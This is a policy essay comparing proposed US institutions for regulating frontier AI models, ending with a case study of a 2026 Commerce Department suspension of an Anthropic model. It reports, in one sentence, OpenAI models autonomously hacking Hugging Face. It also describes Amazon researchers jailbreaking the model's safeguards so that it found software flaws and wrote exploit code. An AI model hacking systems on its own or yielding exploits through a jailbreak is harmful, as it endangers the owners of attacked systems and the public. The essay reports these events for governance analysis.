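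Senator Maria Cantwell's plan relies on NIST, the standards agency that already houses the testing center. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), published on October 7, NIST would write measurable safety standards and update them regularly. Developers could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed that it met them. NIST has the technical culture for this, but it has never been a regulator, so either it would have to change in character or another agency would have to enforce its standards. The plan is an outline, but Cantwell is the committee's senior Democrat and likely to chair it from January.

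The table compares these proposals with the European Union's AI Office, which already supervises general-purpose models.

| Proposal or body | Location and leadership | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | New cabinet-level department | Company submits plans and needs approval | Permanent ban on superintelligence; immediate pause on advanced AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department; the secretary picks an under secretary | Company publishes a report; no approval | Temporary emergency orders from the secretary |
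| Cantwell's framework | NIST, within the Commerce Department, writes the standards | Model must pass an independent audit | No release without the audit |
| EU AI Office | European Commission; a senior official runs it | Company documents the model; no approval | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers and economists, though some of them promote AI research and industry rather than supervise anyone. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks.

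The act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access, and order a company to fix the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office oversaw a code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the legal duties still apply to it. Britain's institute probably has more technical staff than the AI Office, but it cannot require companies to give it access to their models.

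Under European law, national authorities oversee most high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, while the AI Office concentrates on the underlying models. This division is a plausible answer to the problem Ofcom had with Grok, but it is too early to say how well it works because the enforcement powers are only a few months old.

### Capture, cost and early rules

Opponents of a dedicated regulator worry that the industry will capture it. The agency would constantly meet the same few companies, hire from them and rely on them for information. When OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, critics suspected he wanted to make it expensive for smaller rivals to enter the market. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds address the concern about smaller rivals fairly well. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, told Ripon Advance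 that the act would cover "only the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. But companies may find it easier to influence a regulator that oversees only a handful of them, or a verifier that has only two or three possible clients.

Another concern is the cost of overlapping rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the Cato Institute's response to Cantwell, Londoño (2026) accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry. But he insists that it must be a single statute that overrides state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." His objection is compatible with having a regulator, and the FRONTIER Act partly addresses it. The Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but states could still regulate how people use AI. Calo regards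 state laws as useful experiments, so he would presumably object even to this limited restriction.

The risk of writing rules too early is clearest in the definitions. On September 3, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced three weeks later requires it to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan. That difference could determine whether a company's system is destroyed. The problem with the FRONTIER Act is that the under secretary may raise its computing threshold but not lower it. The bill tells the under secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, but these let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. Supporters of early regulation can say that an agency is supposed to correct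 such mistakes as it learns, but then the statute has to let it make corrections in both directions.

### The security agencies

Some of the knowledge a regulator would need is secret. A tester can't judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous without knowing which details the government is trying to protect. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to test its models for such answers. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign groups are trying to steal a model or use it in an attack.

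Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed building on that knowledge. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department run a program to evaluate advanced AI. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the elections.

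A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency shutdowns of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited a recent incident in which OpenAI models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face without OpenAI intending it. An attack like that can spread in hours, so supporters want an agency that already runs around the clock and can act without holding a public consultation first.

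Homeland Security's Transportation Security Administration regulated pipeline cybersecurity quickly, but it did not know the industry well enough to get the details right at first. After criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to shut down in May 2021, the agency issued binding orders to pipeline operators within three weeks. It issued a second, more detailed order that July but did not make the text public. Operators complained that some of its requirements suited office computers better than pipeline equipment, and a year later the agency replaced it with a more flexible version. Homeland Security would probably have the same difficulty with frontier models, especially since its cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

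Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A company cannot easily contest a classified finding, and a hospital that depends on the model may never learn why it is no longer available. Courts and congressional committees can review secret evidence, but that protects the company better than it protects everyone else, who would have to trust the result.

Security agencies also tend to look for weapons, hackers and foreign rivals, and have little reason to look into biased hiring software or bad medical advice. They are large users of AI themselves, and an agency that wants the most capable model for its own work may be reluctant to restrict it. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes a June presidential memorandum that speeds up the adoption of AI across the national security agencies. An executive order from the same week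 gives the government early access to some frontier models but rejects mandatory licensing.

In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its findings should arrive around the beginning of February 2027. The director coordinates the intelligence agencies and cannot regulate companies. The task force is therefore advisory, but it has unusually good access to secret information and to the president. Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

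Congress could let the security agencies supply intelligence and testing while a civilian agency makes the decision. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. That clause appears to conflict with the Homeland Security bill, so Congress would have to choose which department gives the order. Like the bill on the testing center, these bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them before then.

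## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

Supporters of these plans disagree partly about facts. Engler's plan for stronger sectoral regulators works only if dozens of agencies can hire people who understand AI. A dedicated regulator needs such people in only one agency, but many of its supporters also want to keep politicians away from its decisions, and the Supreme Court has made that harder. Anyone who thinks existing law is enough has to account for the Trump administration's use of export controls in June 2026 to take two frontier models off the market.

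### Hiring for one agency or for many

The most detailed evidence across many agencies dates from 2022. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether federal agencies had carried out a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided these into 45 requirements and searched public documents in October and November 2022 for evidence that each had been met. They could confirm fewer than 40 percent. Their detailed count is lower, with 11 requirements carried out, seven missed, 26 unclear and one unaccounted for.

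The 2019 order, the most relevant to sectoral regulation, required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans listing their legal authority over AI, the information they collected from companies and any rules they intended to write. The researchers identified 41 agencies that the order probably covered. Only five had published a plan 18 months after the deadline. The Department of Transportation, which contains both the FAA and the road safety agency from Calo's Toyota example, had not. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan. But the Department of Health and Human Services, which contains the FDA, listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions, so an agency that had already worked on AI could produce a good plan.

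The same study found that at least 47 percent of agencies had not published the required inventory of their AI uses. The government's personnel office had also missed its deadlines for creating an AI job category and estimating how many AI specialists each agency needed. Any plan to place AI specialists in many agencies would have to start from this position.

These results measure paperwork, so an agency that never posted a plan might still be able to judge a medical device. The orders were also vague about which agencies they covered, and Lawrence and colleagues got no answer when they asked a member of the responsible committee. They blame unclear instructions, weak leadership and too few experts, but their method cannot separate the effects of the three.

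In October 2023, President Biden ordered a government-wide hiring drive to fix the shortage of experts. Agencies soon had permission to hire but little money, and the consultant Chloe Autio said in Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) that it was already a challenge to get Silicon Valley engineers into government. The White House reported more than 200 hires by July 2024. Split equally among the 24 largest departments and agencies, 200 people would be about eight each. Many of the recruits were hired to help agencies use AI rather than to oversee companies.

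Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The next month agencies began dismissing employees still on probation, which hit recent recruits hardest. In March the administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 technologists who built software for other agencies. The federal civilian workforce shrank from about 2.4 million to about 2.1 million during the year. The closure of 18F shows the risk of putting experts in one place, since one decision removed all of them.

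The administration then began recruiting technologists again. Its US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aimed to place about 1,000 people in agencies for roughly two years each, at salaries of around $150,000 to $200,000. In June 2026 Trump ordered it to hire more cybersecurity specialists. Pay is still a problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal scale at around $250,000, a fraction of what even a median AI specialist can earn in industry. By one estimate that Lawrence and colleagues cite, 60 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent went into government.

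Britain's institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that a single body can recruit if it has interesting work and enough money. CAISI's budget has been too small to show whether an American body could do the same. On this evidence, a central group that lends staff to sectoral regulators, as Clough proposed, looks more realistic than a full team in every agency.

That judgment could change with better figures on how many people in each agency can test an AI model, what they earn, and how many are still there after two years. The Tech Force hires centrally and places people in many agencies, so it will be a fair test of the lending model when its first recruits finish their terms, probably in 2028.

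### What legal independence still protects

The case for an independent commission depends on the law protecting expert judgment from politics. Sanders and Casar's proposal for a cabinet department depends less on that protection, because the president can fire the head of a cabinet department at will anyway.

For 90 years the protection rested on the case of William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC. President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign in 1933 because they disagreed about policy, and fired him when he refused. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so Congress could bar the president from firing commissioners except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

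Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*, the dismissal letters called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities," which is not one of the statute's grounds for removal. Bedoya later left the lawsuit over the firings to look for other work. Slaughter spent most of the next 15 months out of office while the case went through the courts, and then lost. So in practice, the statute had stopped protecting them well before the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

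After *Slaughter*, staggered terms on an AI commission would still slow a president who waited for vacancies, but they would not stop one from firing commissioners. The Federal Reserve is unlikely to be a useful model for protecting them. The Court preserved the Fed's independence in a separate case over Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* explains. But in an earlier order the justices had set the Fed apart because of its unusual structure and its descent from the first national banks, which an AI commission would not share.

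Calo's advisory commission is a harder case. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power," according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But his examples were the federal courts and the Fed, and a body that advises the FAA and the SEC resembles neither. A court could decide that the commission has no executive power because it binds nobody, or that it belongs under the president's control because it helps the president's agencies do their work.

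A revived OTA would be safer. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions" but may not "foist those agencies upon the President," as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. But the office could not enforce rules, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

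It is also doubtful that expert judgment ever depended much on removal protection. The statute protected commissioners, most of whom were lawyers, not the engineers who would test a model. The FDA has never had such protection, and the president can fire its commissioner at will, yet it built a strong scientific reputation. Other safeguards helped when politics intruded. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency's decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. The commissioner publicly stood by her scientists' finding that it was safe, and in 2013 a federal judge ordered the government to lift the restriction.

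That remedy needed a published finding and a court willing to compare it with the decision. Congress can still provide for both after *Slaughter*. A law could require an AI agency to publish its testers' conclusions, and its head to give written reasons for departing from them. The law would not protect the testers' jobs, and nobody yet knows how well it would work for AI. Researchers could find out by comparing how often agency heads overrule their technical staff before and after the ruling, but only at agencies that publish the staff's conclusions.

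### June 2026

*The Many Open Questions* (2026), written by Adam Conner for the legal site Lawfare, describes the administration's arrangements as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. No statute requires a license. The system grew out of an executive order, a secret letter to one company and a request to another.

President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they share it with outside partners. A May draft had allowed 90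 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. But developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers would have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and no public standard exists. The order also came with no dedicated funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

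On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, while the public got Fable 5, with many more. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a "universal jailbreak," a trick that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Amazon researchers then found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

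On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use two of its models. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides give different accounts of the days before. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce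 the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone who has the Amazon report can easily check it.

The fullest public account of the decision comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau and testified to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the letter without a review by other departments, and Kessler said the law required none. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the department's testing center, then called CAISI. He would not confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but insisted the decision rested on the government's own evaluation.

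Amazon found the problem and Commerce made the decision. The center was supposed to do the testing, but its actual role is unclear. Anthropic wrote afterward that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." Neither Kessler nor Anthropic said when the researchers reached that view of the old safeguards. If it was before June 12, Commerce acted against its own experts' assessment. If it was later, Commerce acted before they had finished. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary," with no formal testing process behind it, a stronger claim than the public evidence supports.

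The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export license. It has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this one's breadth unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners from all countries. Export law also controls the release of technology, but a person who types a question into Fable never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model by training on its answers. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to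 bring remote access under export controls, presumably because members doubted that the law already covered it.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on June 23 to have a judge cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

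Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day with a new filter. By Anthropic's figures, the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests. On June 26, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling officials who the partners were. The administration approved a general release on July 8.

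Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the licensing system developed in steps. In his account, the export controls on Anthropic's models made the framework voluntary in name only, and the approval of GPT-5.6 then made government sign-off a formal practice. OpenAI agreed to the request, but it might have done so without Anthropic's example, so Kessler's testimony is better evidence for Conner's view. Asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

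The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner lists several open questions, including which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could cut off Britain's institute, which tested Fable's safeguards before release and has no legal right to see an American model. Outsiders would need the framework, the Amazon report and the center's results with their dates to judge whether the government used its power well. Officials could remove technical details that would help an attacker before releasing these documents.

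### The same case under four arrangements

The table shows how the Fable case might have gone if a different kind of institution had been in charge.

| Arrangement | Who would detect the problem | Who could act | Under what law | Who could review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | Its own testers, or researchers who report to it | Only the company | None | Congress and the public, if it publishes |
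| Sectoral regulator | Probably an outsider who complains | FTC, if the company misled or harmed consumers | Ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Federal courts |
| Dedicated AI regulator | Its staff, auditors or outside researchers | The regulator, or a secretary on its advice | A new AI statute | Federal courts, after a hearing |
| Security agency | Classified testers, or a company that warns them | Commerce now; Homeland Security under the July bill | Export controls, or a new emergency power | Courts, within narrow limits |

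An advisory body would have been enough if Anthropic's account is right. The body's testers could have run Amazon's technique on other models, found the same flaws and published a short report, and Anthropic would have improved its filter without shutting anything down. If Sacks is right, the company had already refused to act on a serious warning, and an advisory body could only have repeated the warning.

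Sectoral regulators are poorly suited to this situation. A bank regulator can tell banks to repair their software, but it has no power over the model that finds flaws in that software. The FTC could have acted if Anthropic had exaggerated its safeguards to customers. But Anthropic had said openly that some jailbreaks would succeed, so the FTC would have had a weak case, and such investigations usually take months.

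A dedicated regulator with power only over releases would probably have missed the problem too, since thousands of hours of testing before June 9 had not prevented it. The regulator would need to keep monitoring models after release and have a way to receive reports like Amazon's. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could then have suspended Fable, but only over an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could have asked for a quick hearing. At that hearing, someone would have had to establish whether the problem was a working cyber weapon, which might meet that test, or a few flaws that older models could also find, which would hardly meet it.

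The government's response was closest to the security model. It acted within days of the launch, faster than a regulator that has to hold a hearing first. But the NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do, while the dispute was over whether Fable's safeguards held, so better classified testing of the kind in the June order would not necessarily have resolved it. Review was also weakest under this model. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from the ordinary route to judicial review, which leaves a company to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic got its models back after two and a half weeks of negotiation, a wait that a smaller developer with only one product might not have survived.
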